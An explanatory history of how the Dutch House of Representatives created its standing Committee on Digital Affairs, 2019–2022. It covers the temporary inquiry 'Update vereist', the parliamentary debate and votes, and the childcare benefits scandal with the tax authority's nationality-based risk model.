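# The Dutch House of Representatives' Committee on Digital Affairs: how it was founded, 2019–2022

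## How House committees work, and how the inquiry into digital policy began

The Committee on Digital Affairs (vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken) is the Dutch House of Representatives' standing committee for digital policy, including artificial intelligence and government algorithms. The House (Tweede Kamer) is the directly elected, 150-seat lower house of the Dutch parliament. The committee has existed since spring 2021. Most standing committees monitor a single ministry, but this one covers a subject that several ministries share. In June 2021, its members wrote to the chairs of the other committees that it was created because there was a House-wide wish for overview and connection in the handling of digital matters (Tweede Kamer, *Reikwijdte taakstelling commissie DiZa en overdracht dossiers*, 2021).

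The main events were these:

- **4 June 2019:** The House adopts a motion by Kees Verhoeven for a temporary committee of inquiry on digitalisation.
- **2 July 2019:** The House sets up the Temporary Committee on the Digital Future (tijdelijke commissie Digitale toekomst).
- **28 May 2020:** The temporary committee presents its final report, "Update vereist" ("Update required"), and recommends a standing committee.
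- **6 October 2020:** The House votes to create that committee after the next elections.
- **17 December 2020:** A separate House inquiry publishes "Ongekend onrecht" ("Unprecedented injustice"), on the childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire), in which the tax authority wrongfully pursued thousands of parents.
- **15 January 2021:** The government resigns over the scandal.
- **Spring 2021:** A newly elected House convenes, and the Committee on Digital Affairs comes into existence.
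- **10 January 2022:** A new government takes office with a state secretary (a junior minister) for digitalisation.

The House voted for the committee ten weeks before the inquiry into the benefits scandal reported, but the committee began its work after the scandal had brought down the government.

### One committee per ministry

Members of the House do most of their detailed work in committees. The House generally has one standing committee (vaste commissie) for each ministry, with a few exceptions such as the committee for European Affairs. The Tweede Kamer's *Voorstel tot algehele herziening van het Reglement van Orde* (2019) proposed new Rules of Procedure that kept this structure, because ministers answer to parliament for their own departments and matching committees make it easier to scrutinise them, examine bills and divide the work. Each party appoints spokespersons (woordvoerders),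 who speak for it on a given subject and follow that subject in committee.

When the government sends the House a bill or a letter, a lead committee handles it first. Martin Bosma, a member for the radical-right PVV, said in the Tweede Kamer debate *Meer parlementaire grip op digitalisering* on 30 September 2020 that the lead committee for a bill depends on who signed it first. If the minister of Home Affairs signed first, for example, the bill goes to the Home Affairs committee. Other interested committees can stay involved as following committees. If two committees both want the lead, members settle the matter outside the meeting.

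Much of this happens in procedure meetings, regular sessions in which committee members decide what to do with incoming documents, which debates to hold and what to ask a minister in writing. The Tweede Kamer's *Besluitenlijst van de procedurevergadering van donderdag 4 juli 2024* (2024) lists fifteen following committees for the Home Affairs committee's procedure meeting of 4 July 2024. All fifteen were following one of the items, and Digital Affairs, by then three years old, was following six.

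In the full House, members can table motions, short written statements on which the House votes. A motion usually asks the government to do something, and the government may decline. In 2019 a motion needed the support of four members besides its proposer. The drafters of the new rules wanted to drop this requirement because for years it had not stopped anyone from tabling a motion.

The Presidium, made up of the Speaker and the deputy speakers, manages the House's own affairs. At one meeting in April 2019, it dealt with the seating of the official reporters in the temporary debating chamber, a study of inheritance tax and a plan for an inquiry into digitalisation. The Presidium also decides whether members' research proposals go to the full House.

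### A subject with several ministers

The one-committee rule works well when a subject has one minister, but digital policy had at least four. From 2018 the minister of Home Affairs was responsible for digital government, the minister of Justice and Security for cybersecurity and cybercrime, the minister for Legal Protection for civil rights in the digital society, and the state secretary for Economic Affairs for the economic side.

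*Update vereist* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), the temporary committee's report, illustrates the result most clearly with three letters about artificial intelligence that the cabinet sent the House on 8 October 2019. The state secretary for Economic Affairs sent an action plan, the minister of Home Affairs wrote about public values and human rights, and the minister for Legal Protection wrote about safeguards against the risks of data analysis by government. The ministers had coordinated the letters, but the House sent them to three committees, where different spokespersons dealt with them separately. It took an attentive member or clerk to notice that they belonged together.

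The choice of committee also affects which questions members ask. Economic Affairs members tend to discuss growth, while Justice members tend to discuss legal protection and security. Raymond Knops, then minister of Home Affairs, told members in March 2020 that his colleagues at Economic Affairs were there to seize the opportunities and his own ministry was there to name the risks. He liked this division because he saw it as a form of checks and balances. That is a fair argument for involving several ministers, but a weaker one for dividing the subject among House committees, because the ministers met every two weeks to compare notes and the committees had no such arrangement.

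Committees also had little time for digital matters, because each handled them alongside a much larger portfolio. Often only a handful of members worked on the subject at any given time.

In 2003 the House had added "theme committees" to its rules to handle subjects of this kind, meaning matters of great public importance that no single ministry was responsible for. One of the first two dealt with technology policy. The House set up only one more, on livestock farming in 2010, and the drafters of the new rules proposed abolishing theme committees, arguing that a temporary committee could do the same job.

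### From unease to a temporary committee

Kathalijne Buitenweg of the green party GroenLinks, who went on to chair the inquiry, wrote in the foreword to *Update vereist* that the inquiry grew out of a "slumbering unease". Her party colleague Laura Bromet told the House in the September 2020 debate that the initiative came from the discomfort she had sometimes felt as economic affairs spokesperson when digitalisation came up. Van Gent, a member for the conservative-liberal VVD, recalled a briefing shortly after he entered the House, where two clerks explained to him and Chris van Dam how politicians dealt with digitalisation. Van Dam said during the briefing that there was much to improve, which Van Gent also thought but kept to himself.

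The first formal step came on 20 February 2019, when the Presidium set up a working group to study the scope of "a theme committee on digitalisation", according to decision lists published by the Tweede Kamer (2019). Its members were Buitenweg, Van Dam, Verhoeven and Jan Middendorp. The group proposed a temporary committee of inquiry, but on 24 April the Presidium refused to pass the proposal on to the House, and the decision list does not include a reason.

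Bosma, who sat on the Presidium at the time, gave his account in the 2020 debate. He described a lobby for a permanent committee, with one colleague after another coming by to plead for it, until the proposal reached the Presidium "and the Presidium said no". Members who fail there, he said, try again through the full House, and he saw nothing wrong with that. His account simplifies events slightly, because the proposal that the Presidium turned down in April was for a temporary committee, and its decision lists for those months record no vote on a permanent one. Bosma argued that the temporary committee was a way of getting the permanent one, but that is a claim about motives, which the decision lists can neither confirm nor refute.

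The second attempt came on 29 May 2019, in a short plenary debate on digital government (Tweede Kamer, *Digitale Overheid*, 2019). Speakers had two minutes each, and few members attended. Verhoeven, of the social-liberal party D66, tabled a motion with the three other members of the working group. In *Motie van het lid Verhoeven c.s.*, Verhoeven, Middendorp and colleagues (2019) wrote that digitalisation had overarching themes that the existing standing committees could not handle effectively, and asked the Presidium to propose a temporary committee of inquiry before the summer recess. The chair observed that this was an internal matter for the House. Knops, the state secretary representing the government, called the motion sympathetic without commenting further.

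Verhoeven was an obvious person to move it. Between 2016 and 2019 he wrote policy papers on the security of internet-connected devices, on competition in the digital economy and, with Middendorp, on online identity and personal data. In the same period he introduced a bill on how the government should weigh its use of software vulnerabilities.

The House adopted the motion on 4 June, unanimously according to the working group, which would mean that Bosma's own party voted for it. The Presidium then quickly changed course. By 12 June it was asking the Social Affairs committee to coordinate a study with the digitalisation committee "still to be set up", and on 26 June it approved the working group's proposal. On 2 July the Speaker proposed that the House agree, and it did so without a count (Tweede Kamer, *Stemming brief Tijdelijke commissie Digitale toekomst*, 2019).

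In their proposal for the inquiry, *Parlementair Onderzoek Digitale Toekomst*, Buitenweg, Van Dam and colleagues (2019) wrote that digitalisation was changing society and the House was lagging behind. They said it lacked knowledge and grip and was "in a certain sense powerless". The inquiry would stay out of the standing committees' fields, and scrutiny of the cabinet would remain where it was. They preferred a temporary committee because a fixed beginning and end imposes discipline, and they pointed to earlier inquiries into house prices and government IT projects that had produced tangible results.

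Bosma clearly thought the outcome was settled in advance, and joked about the suspense over what a temporary committee full of people who wanted a permanent committee might recommend. The trade magazine Computable (2020) also reported that the idea of a standing committee was already circulating before the inquiry started. The written plan was more open. Buitenweg and colleagues listed as possible results a framework for weighing digital questions, an "institutional direction" and a list of themes for the existing committees to take up. Buitenweg told the House that she and her colleagues had discussed for quite some time what form to choose. Members could have favoured a permanent committee from the start and still needed to work out how to set it up. But the inquiry was not disinterested, because the four people who designed it also made up a majority of the committee that carried it out.

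### Who sat on it

The House appointed seven members, three of them from parties in the governing coalition (VVD, CDA and D66) and four from the opposition.

| Member | Party | Part in the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Kathalijne Buitenweg | GroenLinks (green) | Working group; co-signed the motion; chair |
| Kees Verhoeven | D66 (social-liberal) | Working group; moved the motion; vice-chair |
| Jan Middendorp | VVD (conservative-liberal) | Working group; co-signed the motion |
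| Chris van Dam | CDA (Christian democratic) | Working group; co-signed the motion |
| Danai van Weerdenburg | PVV (radical right) | Member |
| Farid Azarkan | DENK (with its base among voters of migrant background) | Member |
| Gerrit Jan van Otterloo | 50Plus (pensioners' interests) | Member |

At their first meeting, on 3 July 2019, the members elected Buitenweg chair and Verhoeven vice-chair, although Verhoeven had moved the motion that led to the committee and might have expected to chair it. Bosma later spoke of a lobby for the post and hinted at bad blood between the two. Buitenweg replied that she and Verhoeven had worked together very well.

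### A question about the House itself

The committee's main question was how the House could strengthen its knowledge of digitalisation and gain more control over the desirable and undesirable developments that come with it. The three sub-questions were which broad themes would need the House's attention in the near future, what the House could learn from its own record and from other parliaments and layers of government, and what expertise, organisation and institutions it needed.

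The committee's assignment concerned only how the House organises its own work. It did not have to decide whether the police should use facial recognition or how the state should regulate algorithms. Its seven parties would hardly have agreed on such matters, but the narrow assignment allowed members from GroenLinks to the PVV to sign one report. Many outsiders missed the distinction. At the report's presentation, Buitenweg told the press that the committee had welcomed the flood of letters from people in the field, but that its question was how politicians could best organise their handling of the subject, as Computable reported. She told the House that some people had found the assignment disappointingly narrow and had hoped for a full digital agenda.

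The committee had outside researchers do much of the digging, and *Update vereist* contains a full account of the method. There were three commissioned studies:

- The Rathenau Institute, a Dutch research institute for technology and society, compared how other parliaments deal with digitalisation. It surveyed ten countries from its desk and then studied Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and Norway more closely, through interviews and visits.
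- Radboud University in Nijmegen analysed the House's own debates on digital questions between 2009 and 2019, and drew up a framework to help members take a position earlier.
- Utrecht University's consultancy for public administration, USBO Advies, examined three cases, among them 5G and automatic number-plate recognition, to find out what members had needed to know in order to protect public values.

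The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending, contributed a factsheet on the common themes in ten years of its audits. A sounding board of four outside experts commented on the drafts.

Committee members themselves heard from regulators, advisory councils, universities and campaign groups at three public round tables in September 2019. Participants included the data protection authority, the National Ombudsman and the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom. Three more round tables followed in February and March 2020, one on law and supervision, one with business and a trade union, and one with municipalities and provinces. A delegation went to Brussels on 2 December 2019 to see how the European Parliament and the European Commission handled digital policy, and met Commission and Parliament staff, Dutch diplomats and three Dutch members of the European Parliament.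 On 3 February 2020 the committee held a public symposium with Margrethe Vestager, the European commissioner for competition and digital policy, who said that even the greatest experts do not know exactly how technology will change people's lives.

The committee planned informal talks with the three members of government who each claimed to coordinate digital policy. In January 2020 it spoke with Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for Economic Affairs, who was responsible for the economic side of that policy. The coronavirus crisis prevented the talks arranged for March with Knops and with Ferd Grapperhaus, the minister of Justice and Security. The members wrote the report remotely that spring, went through five rounds of drafts and adopted the text on 14 May 2020, two weeks before they presented it.

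## What "Update vereist" found, and how the House decided

"Update vereist" argues for a standing committee through four linked claims. The House divides digital subjects among its committees. The committee that receives a subject then largely determines which opportunities, risks and values members discuss. Questions that involve several committees get too little attention, and because nobody works on digital affairs as a whole, the House builds up little knowledge of them. The House's temporary committee had better evidence for some of these claims than for others.

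### From three letters to a diagnosis

The main example for the first claim was a set of three cabinet letters on artificial intelligence, dated 8 October 2019, which went to three committees. This mattered because the follow-up differed by ministry. Companies' use of AI was mostly a matter for European rules, while the government's use was mostly a national matter. A member who handled only the Economic Affairs letter could follow the European side closely yet miss the safeguards for citizens whose data the government analysed. Buitenweg described the habit behind this in the Tweede Kamer debate on the report. She said members see a minister's name on a letter, decide that it belongs to their committee, and ignore the rest.

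The letters show that the House split up a subject that the cabinet had at least coordinated. The temporary committee did not trace what happened to the letters in the three committees, so it is unclear whether members overlooked anything as a result. When the Home Affairs committee asked for other examples of digital subjects going back and forth between committees, the temporary committee named five subjects, including facial recognition and cybersecurity, but described no actual case, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020).

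Utrecht University's case studies supported the second claim. Economic affairs spokespersons did most of the debating on 5G mobile networks. Health spokespersons took much less part, although health was also at stake. When the parties debated cameras that read number plates automatically, they argued about how long the authorities could keep the records, but did not discuss how widely the authorities should use the cameras or whether the technology was desirable at all. The Tweede Kamer report has a third example, from the Social Affairs committee. Its members treated companies that match supply and demand online mainly as a question of social security and self-employment, and paid less attention to their matching algorithms.

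These cases suggest that committees influenced the debates, but committees were not the only influence. Rising geopolitical tension moved the 5G debate from the economy to security. It is not clear that a different committee would have asked the basic question about the number plates. The temporary committee wrote only of a "risk" that the receiving committee determines what members discuss.

"Update vereist" illustrated its third claim with facial recognition, which is used by shopkeepers and the police and in public spaces. No committee covered the whole subject. The members borrowed a comparison of digital technology to an iceberg from Waag, an Amsterdam organisation for technology and society. Users see the tip, which is also what members of the House tended to react to. The suppliers, the places where companies store the data, the business model and the question of how regulators can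 check any of it are below the water.

The fourth claim was about knowledge. Each standing committee has a knowledge agenda (kennisagenda), a list of subjects on which it will build its own expertise, and a budget for researching them. Only three committees had explicitly put digital subjects on theirs. Justice and Security looked at cybersecurity, Home Affairs at digital government, and Economic Affairs chiefly at the economic opportunities. Researchers from Radboud University also found that the House made little use of its earlier debates on similar questions. Ministries were sending more and more agendas and monitoring reports, but members did not feel more in control as a result. Organisations outside the House did not know whom to approach about a subject that crossed policy fields.

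The existing committees had shown signs of improvement. In 2020 the Agriculture committee added big data to its knowledge agenda, and the Social Affairs committee added the effects of online platforms and robots on the labour market. The temporary committee acknowledged this but still thought that separate efforts would leave no committee responsible for the broader questions.

### Many questions, few rules

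The Radboud researchers also found that, on digital policy, the House mostly raised matters of public concern, and did less to make law or scrutinise the government. Members asked questions after alarming news reports, such as those about the facial-recognition company Clearview or SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud through data analysis. They asked the cabinet for targets, action plans, studies and overviews. They seldom pushed for regulation, and where they did set a clear direction, results came slowly.

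Members did submit motions and amendments on the number-plate law, and a policy paper by Middendorp and Verhoeven on online identity led to an amendment to the bill on digital government. The number-plate law complicates the temporary committee's argument, because it is a rare instance of the House shaping the rules but also an example of a debate that was too narrow, so members can evidently regulate more without asking broader questions. The Tweede Kamer report also does not compare digital policy with other fields, so it is hard to say whether the House was unusually hesitant about digital policy or generally works this way.

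Much of the regulation came from the European Union, and the House knew little about how those plans were drawn up. Middendorp had tried to change this with a motion on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It asked the cabinet to send the House its position before the European Commission published the proposal, and to share the positions of other member states. The cabinet did both in May and June 2020, according to the Tweede Kamer's list of answers, so the existing instruments could work when a member used them in time.

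### The warning from Germany

The temporary committee took its foreign comparison from the Rathenau Instituut's *More grip on digitisation* (2020). No two of the ten parliaments in the first round handled digital policy in quite the same way. Of the five the researchers studied closely, only Germany's had a standing committee for it. The British parliament used temporary committees, the US Congress had extensive staff support, and Norway had a cross-party group that met informally five times a year to discuss new technology. The Danish example was a working group on the UN's sustainable development goals, which interested the Dutch members because it coordinated other committees' work.

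The Bundestag, Germany's directly elected chamber, decided in 2013 to create a standing Committee on the Digital Agenda, on the advice of a temporary committee. The Dutch members were considering almost exactly the same step, and the German results were discouraging. The German committee dealt with four of the fourteen ministries. Bundestag committees that match a single ministry have more status and more often take the lead on important government documents, including bills, so the digital committee mostly advised other committees. Its members did, however, learn about digital subjects, write briefings for their party colleagues and sometimes replace them in debates.

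In the British parliament, by contrast, several committees ran inquiries on closely related digital subjects. This caused some friction, but people in parliament found it useful to have the same question examined from more than one field. Their experience suggests that spreading digital subjects across committees is not a fault in itself. But the British committees have a strong research tradition and much more staff support than the Dutch ones, which may be why this approach caused them fewer problems.

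The Dutch members concluded from Germany's example that a digital committee needed a corresponding minister, so theirs would deal primarily with the member of government responsible for digitalisation. If the cabinet spread that responsibility over several ministries, the House would choose one minister as the committee's main counterpart, and the committee could invite the others when needed. The committee would otherwise have the same place in the House's structure as other standing committees.

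### Five recommendations, five tasks

The Tweede Kamer report has five recommendations:

1. Set up a standing committee for Digital Affairs after the next elections.
2. Have that committee draw up a knowledge agenda on digitalisation every year, with suggestions from other committees and from research bodies.
3. Support the other committees. The new committee's clerk, knowledge coordinator, information specialist and EU specialist would watch for digital questions elsewhere in the House and help on request.
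4. Make sure that laws and supervision leave no gaps, partly by hearing regularly from the many regulators involved.
5. Pay extra attention to EU legislation, and get information about proposals and the Dutch position early enough to influence them.

The first recommendation came with five tasks for the committee:

- to scrutinise the responsible minister and handle that minister's bills;
- to explore current and future digital developments that cross committee boundaries, and put them on the agenda;
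- to inform other committees about relevant developments;
- to take the lead in the coherent treatment of digital questions that cross committee boundaries;
- to act as a point of contact for the cabinet, civil society, business and researchers.

Every standing committee performs the first task. The fourth is ambitious, and the members did not describe how the committee would claim a subject that another committee also wanted. In the Tweede Kamer's list of answers, they said they were confident that a primary minister would prevent the German problem. That seems right for that minister's bills and letters, but a bill from Justice and Security would still go to the Justice committee.

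The Home Affairs committee submitted 27 written questions. Among other things, it asked why digitalisation deserved a committee when privacy and discrimination also concerned every policy field, and whether the House was heading for "committee inflation". The temporary committee's members replied that digitalisation was changing every part of life. They compared it with finance and European policy, specialist subjects that matter in every committee but also have their own. European policy is a good precedent, but the members gave no test for deciding which theme should get the next committee.

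### The debate of 30 September 2020

The temporary committee defended its report in the full House on the evening of 30 September 2020. Van der Molen (CDA), Bromet (GroenLinks), Van Gent (VVD) and Sienot (D66) welcomed it and asked how the new committee would work. Bosma (PVV), the last to speak, was the only outright critic.

Bosma first complained that the outcome had been fixed in advance. Buitenweg answered that the members had known they wanted to bring knowledge together but not how, and that they had found the German model unattractive because its committee lacked power. Her answer leaves much of his complaint unanswered. But the complaint mattered less than the time he spent on it suggests, because he went on to say that he had no problem with a standing committee. His real objection was that the report was unfinished, since the members had not worked out how the committee would operate.

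Bosma, himself a Home Affairs spokesperson, next argued that the House already had such a committee. The Home Affairs committee scrutinised Knops, who coordinated the digitalisation of government and was by then state secretary for Home Affairs again after a temporary spell as minister. Verhoeven replied that Grapperhaus and Keijzer also called themselves coordinators, which he considered a good argument for having one minister. Buitenweg pointed out that the House already had a separate committee for Kingdom Relations, although one ministry was responsible for both that subject and home affairs. She said Digital Affairs could work similarly, taking over Knops's digital portfolio and inviting other ministers for the rest. Her answer dealt with the charge of duplication fairly well, but it also confirmed that another committee might lose work.

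Bosma's main worry was that if the new committee could claim every subject involving IT, members would have constant small disputes with no one to settle them. Nearly everything government does involves IT, he said, including the work of the intelligence services, the population register and much of defence. Van der Molen answered that the European Affairs committee had not taken over every European subject. Bosma thought European subjects were easier to separate, since the documents come from Brussels, and could not recall a single dispute. Verhoeven recalled that members had disagreed over whether the European public prosecutor belonged to Justice or European Affairs, and there were similar questions about the EU budget, farm policy and privacy rules.

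The existing system was less tidy than Bosma suggested, but when Sienot asked how the House would divide subjects between committees in future, Verhoeven conceded that there was no clear way to do it. He said members would have to discuss it among themselves, but never said who would decide if they disagreed. He suggested that the new committee could handle all of 5G, since it involved health, security and the economy. Bosma immediately asked what the digital specialists knew about health. It was a good question, because the Utrecht researchers had found that health spokespersons were too little involved in the 5G debate, and moving the subject to another committee would not by itself bring them in. Verhoeven replied that nobody was taking anything away and that the House would handle the subject better.

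Buitenweg had a more workable model, which she explained with an example Bromet had raised first: CoronaMelder, the government's contact-tracing app. The legislation had gone to the Health committee, whose members suddenly faced questions about Bluetooth and about whether Apple and Google were building a surveillance infrastructure that would be hard to dismantle. Spokespersons from other committees had to help. Ideally, Buitenweg said, a digital committee would have considered these questions beforehand, and the Health committee could have used its work. Otherwise, Digital Affairs could join in, while Health kept its say over how the app fitted into testing policy. Because the committees would share the subject, it would matter less which one owned it. Bosma unkindly called this a help desk, but the description is close to the third of the five tasks.

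Buitenweg used the same example to answer Van der Molen, who feared that members outside the new committee would behave as if they had outsourced the subject to it. She could imagine more members taking an interest instead, once they saw digitalisation as a matter of political choice. She had no evidence for this, so only experience with the committee could settle Van der Molen's concern.

Sienot pressed the other speakers on whether the next cabinet should have a minister for digital affairs. In June the temporary committee had written that it had not studied how the cabinet should organise itself. Verhoeven now went further, saying that the committee's members considered a coordinating minister "very logical", although the choice was not theirs to make. Bosma found it constitutionally odd that a committee whose assignment concerned the House was giving advice about the cabinet. Verhoeven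 agreed that the decision was for others, but argued that anyone designing a committee has to think about which minister it will deal with.

Sienot had also asked what would make a year of the new committee's work a success. Neither Buitenweg nor Verhoeven answered, so the House created the committee without agreeing on how to judge it.

### The motion and the amendment

At the end of the debate, Van der Molen tabled a motion, *Motie van het lid Van der Molen c.s.* (Van der Molen, Bromet and colleagues, 2020). It proposed that the House adopt the temporary committee's recommendations and declare its firm intention to set up a standing committee for Digital Affairs after the next elections. Bromet, Van Gent, Sienot and Van Brenk of 50Plus co-signed it. The motion does not cover a minister for digital affairs or how to settle disputes between committees.

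The House voted on 6 October 2020. Every party group and independent member listed in the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Meer parlementaire grip op digitalisering* (2020) supported the motion, except the PVV. Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV had sat on the temporary committee, and Buitenweg had signed the foreword to its report on her behalf as well. Dutch party groups normally vote as a bloc, so the result doesn't show whether she personally opposed the motion. The PVV gave its reasons only in Bosma's speech.

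A motion of this kind expresses an intention, so the next House could have dropped it. After an election, the parties forming a cabinet could also have divided digital policy among several ministries again, and members might then have concluded that a digital committee had no natural place. Van der Molen and six others prevented both outcomes with an amendment to the new Rules of Procedure, which the House was already revising.

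The amendment, paper 35 322, nr. 25, dates from 18 December 2020. In *Amendement van het lid Van der Molen c.s.*, Van der Molen, Buitenweg and colleagues (2020) inserted the words "for Digital Affairs" after "standing committees" in article 7.1. They wrote in their explanatory note that they wanted the committee to be set up however the cabinet negotiations divided up the subject. Five of the seven signatories had been members of the temporary committee. "Ongekend onrecht" had been published the day before, but the signatories cited only the October motion in their note and did not mention the benefits scandal.

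The House adopted the amendment on 25 February 2021. This time the PVV voted in favour, and only the SGP, a small orthodox Protestant party that had supported the motion in October, voted against. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Algehele herziening van het Reglement van Orde* (2021) contains no explanation for either change. The House then passed the revised rules, with only the Party for the Animals against, and decided that they would take effect on the day the newly elected House first met. From that day the committee had a firm legal basis, but the new members still had to decide which minister it would scrutinise and what it could take over from other committees.

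## The childcare benefits scandal and what it had to do with the committee

The Committee on Digital Affairs began work a few months after the government fell over the childcare benefits scandal. The committee's work covers government algorithms, and the tax authority had used one to choose whom to check, so the scandal may have led to the committee's creation. Whether it did depends partly on how far people at the time saw the scandal as a digital problem.

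### How parents ended up in debt

Childcare benefit, introduced in 2005, is a government contribution to the cost of childcare that parents receive as an advance. The tax authority's benefits department awards, pays and recovers it, while the Ministry of Social Affairs sets the conditions. *Ongekend onrecht* (Tweede Kamer, 2020), the report of the House's inquiry, traces the trouble back to the law itself. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for disputes over such benefits, recommended a clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the department had to work like a machine and that exceptions would hinder it. Members of the House considered adding the clause themselves but dropped the idea.

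Until 2011 the department's computer system was so poor that officials checked applications only after paying out, sometimes up to five years later. By then parents had usually spent the money on childcare.

Officials selected some parents individually and others as a group, because of the childcare provider they used. If the tax authority suspected a provider or childminding agency of fraud, it could stop the benefits of that provider's customers all at once, sometimes mid-year and before looking at any individual parent. From 2013 a special team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), investigated such providers. Officials called this the "80/20" approach because they assumed, without figures to support it, that 80% of the parents in a group were in the wrong. In the CAF 11 case, investigators concluded that the provider had not committed fraud, but the tax authority pursued its customers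 anyway.

When officials checked a parent, they could reclaim the whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a personal contribution not paid in full. The law did not require this "all or nothing" rule. In 2009 the tax authority asked the state's lawyer whether it could reduce the benefit to zero if parents had not paid their full share. The lawyer advised judging each case individually and saw room for a proportional award, but thought the strict reading could also be argued. The tax authority chose the strict reading, and the Council of State let it stand. Officials then applied it to administrative mistakes as well. Parents with the lowest incomes received the highest benefits, so they generally faced the largest claims.

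Parents who could not repay could ask for a personal payment plan with monthly amounts they could afford. After two years, the tax authority stopped actively collecting what was left. But it refused such a plan if it thought the debt was probably due to "intent or gross negligence". Parents with that label had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments. If they fell behind, the tax authority could seize their car or force them to sell their home, and debt counsellors could turn them away.

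Parents often got the label for as little as reporting too late that a child had stopped attending childcare, and in many cases no second official reviewed the decision. An internal memo from February 2016 proposed labelling every parent who owed more than €3,000, without any check, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. The inquiry's members learned of this memo the day after their last public hearing, and when they reported, they still did not know whether anyone had acted on it.

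Appeals gave parents little protection. The department handled objections slowly, and the officials who reviewed them were not independent of those who had made the original decisions. The Council of State did not abandon the all-or-nothing rule until 23 October 2019. That December the cabinet introduced a proportional calculation.

Estimates of the number of victims depend on who is counted. The National Ombudsman's report of August 2017 concerned 232 families, all from CAF 11. In March 2020 Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary then responsible for benefits, told the House that 25,000 to 35,000 people had received the intent-or-negligence label between 2012 and 2019. A few months later she reported that 94% of the labels in a sample of these cases were unjustified by current standards. Her figures leave out parents who had to repay a full year's benefit without getting the label,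 so they do not cover all the families harmed, but they show that CAF 11 was only a small part of the problem.

### The risk classification model

A computer system introduced in 2011 allowed the department to check more applications before paying them. Political pressure to do so increased sharply in spring 2013, when the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected rent and healthcare benefits using false addresses. Frans Weekers, the state secretary for Finance, promised the House stricter checks and warned that they might also affect well-meaning citizens, for instance by making them wait longer for their money. The department received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it saved the same amount every year by making fewer wrong payments. Its managers worked to that target until 2019.

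Officials used the risk classification model to help decide which applications to check. The model was self-learning. It used examples of correct and incorrect applications to find patterns in several dozen indicators, then flagged new applications that seemed likely to be wrong. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to the Tweede Kamer inquiry report, the Data Protection Authority (the Dutch privacy regulator) concluded in 2020 that this use of nationality had been improper and discriminatory from at least March 2016 until October 2018. Officials checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask for more evidence, while the model itself did not stop benefits or demand repayment.

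The model was probably not the main cause of the harm. The tax authority was already stopping benefits by group in the early years of the scheme, and the all-or-nothing rule goes back to the legal advice of 2009. The CAF cases began with suspicions about a childcare provider. Even if officials had selected applications for review at random, a parent with a missing signature would still have lost a year's benefit.

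But the selection mattered greatly because the penalties were so harsh. In late 2013, officials noted in a plan for tackling bad childminding agencies that most agencies and parents had something wrong in their contracts or timesheets. If that was true, almost any parent using these agencies could have ended up in debt after a strict check, and most avoided it because nobody checked them. The law, the courts and the methods of collection explain why the damage was so severe, but the model helps explain who suffered it. People without Dutch nationality were at a disadvantage for at least two and a half years.

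### The inquiry and its verdict

Bart Snels of GroenLinks proposed the inquiry on 27 May 2020, the day before the temporary committee presented "Update vereist". The House adopted his motion on 2 June and installed the inquiry committee on 2 July. Chris van Dam, who had just finished his work on the temporary committee, became chair of the inquiry committee. The other seven members were Van Wijngaarden (VVD), Van Aalst (PVV), Belhaj (D66), Van der Lee (GroenLinks), Renske Leijten of the left-wing Socialist Party (SP), Kuiken of the Labour Party (PvdA) and Van Kooten-Arissen, who had her own group.

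They spent the summer and autumn going through documents and holding private preliminary talks, and from 16 to 26 November they questioned ministers, former ministers and senior officials in public and under oath. The House wanted a report before the Christmas recess, so it had asked them only to find out what ministers and top officials had known about the harsh approach, how they had steered it and why it had lasted so long. The assignment did not cover the House's own role, blacklists, or risk profiles that included nationality, although the Data Protection Authority investigated how the department had used nationality.

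The members published their findings on 17 December 2020. They concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law and that the legislature, the administration and the courts were at fault. They also assessed the ministers individually.

| Minister | Post | What the inquiry concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Frans Weekers | State secretary for Finance until early 2014 | Initiated the tougher approach to benefit fraud and received signals about high repayments, but did not know all of the department's methods |
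| Lodewijk Asscher | Minister of Social Affairs until October 2017 | Approved tougher action against childcare providers and heard about high repayments, but concentrated on the quality of childcare and a new funding system |
| Eric Wiebes | State secretary for Finance from 2014 to 2017 | Had doubts about the all-or-nothing rule but did not change it; knew how the department had treated the CAF 11 parents from August 2017 |
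| Menno Snel | State secretary for Finance from October 2017 | At first took CAF 11 for an isolated case; paused forced collection in similar cases only in November 2019, after the House had pressed him |
| Tamara van Ark | State secretary for Social Affairs from October 2017 | Saw high repayments as a normal result of paying advances until she learned more about CAF 11 in September 2018 |
| Mark Rutte | Prime minister | Helped initiate a tough approach to fraud across government; knew of the problems with childcare benefit by May 2019 at the latest |

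Rutte had chaired a ministerial committee on fraud from 2013. He acknowledged under questioning that its emphasis on toughness might have made officials feel they could overstep limits, but he did not think this justified what they did.

Senior tax officials knew that group checks could hit innocent parents. In 2015 they made it an action point to tell their political superiors about the "dilemma" of the 80/20 approach. The item stayed on their list for a long time and then disappeared, and the inquiry found no sign that anyone had acted on it. The members accepted that ministers had lacked important information, but pointed out that Snel had not asked whether the problems went beyond CAF 11.

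The members were just as critical of the judges, who in their view had neglected their duty to protect individual citizens. They also held parliament, along with the cabinet, responsible for passing a law so rigid that officials could hardly take personal circumstances into account. In his speech at the presentation, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, Van Dam (2020) added that politicians had helped create this culture through their overheated debate about fraud. The House had kept its own conduct out of the assignment, so the members deserve credit for raising it anyway.

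The members also found that the House had repeatedly received answers that were late, incomplete or wrong. In September 2017, less than a month after the Ombudsman's report, Wiebes told the House in writing that there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessary harm when the department stopped and reclaimed their benefits. He later told the inquiry that this answer was "idiotic". In March 2017 a specialist in the department had written a memo to its managers about the mistakes and argued for compensation, but nobody had told Wiebes. The members found that in several cases officials had let the legal or political outcome they wanted determine what they released to the House, in response to freedom of information requests and in court files. Every ministry they had examined at any length also kept its records poorly. Record-keeping is partly a digital matter, but the members treated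 it as a job for the cabinet and the top civil servants and did not connect it with the House's plans for a digital committee.

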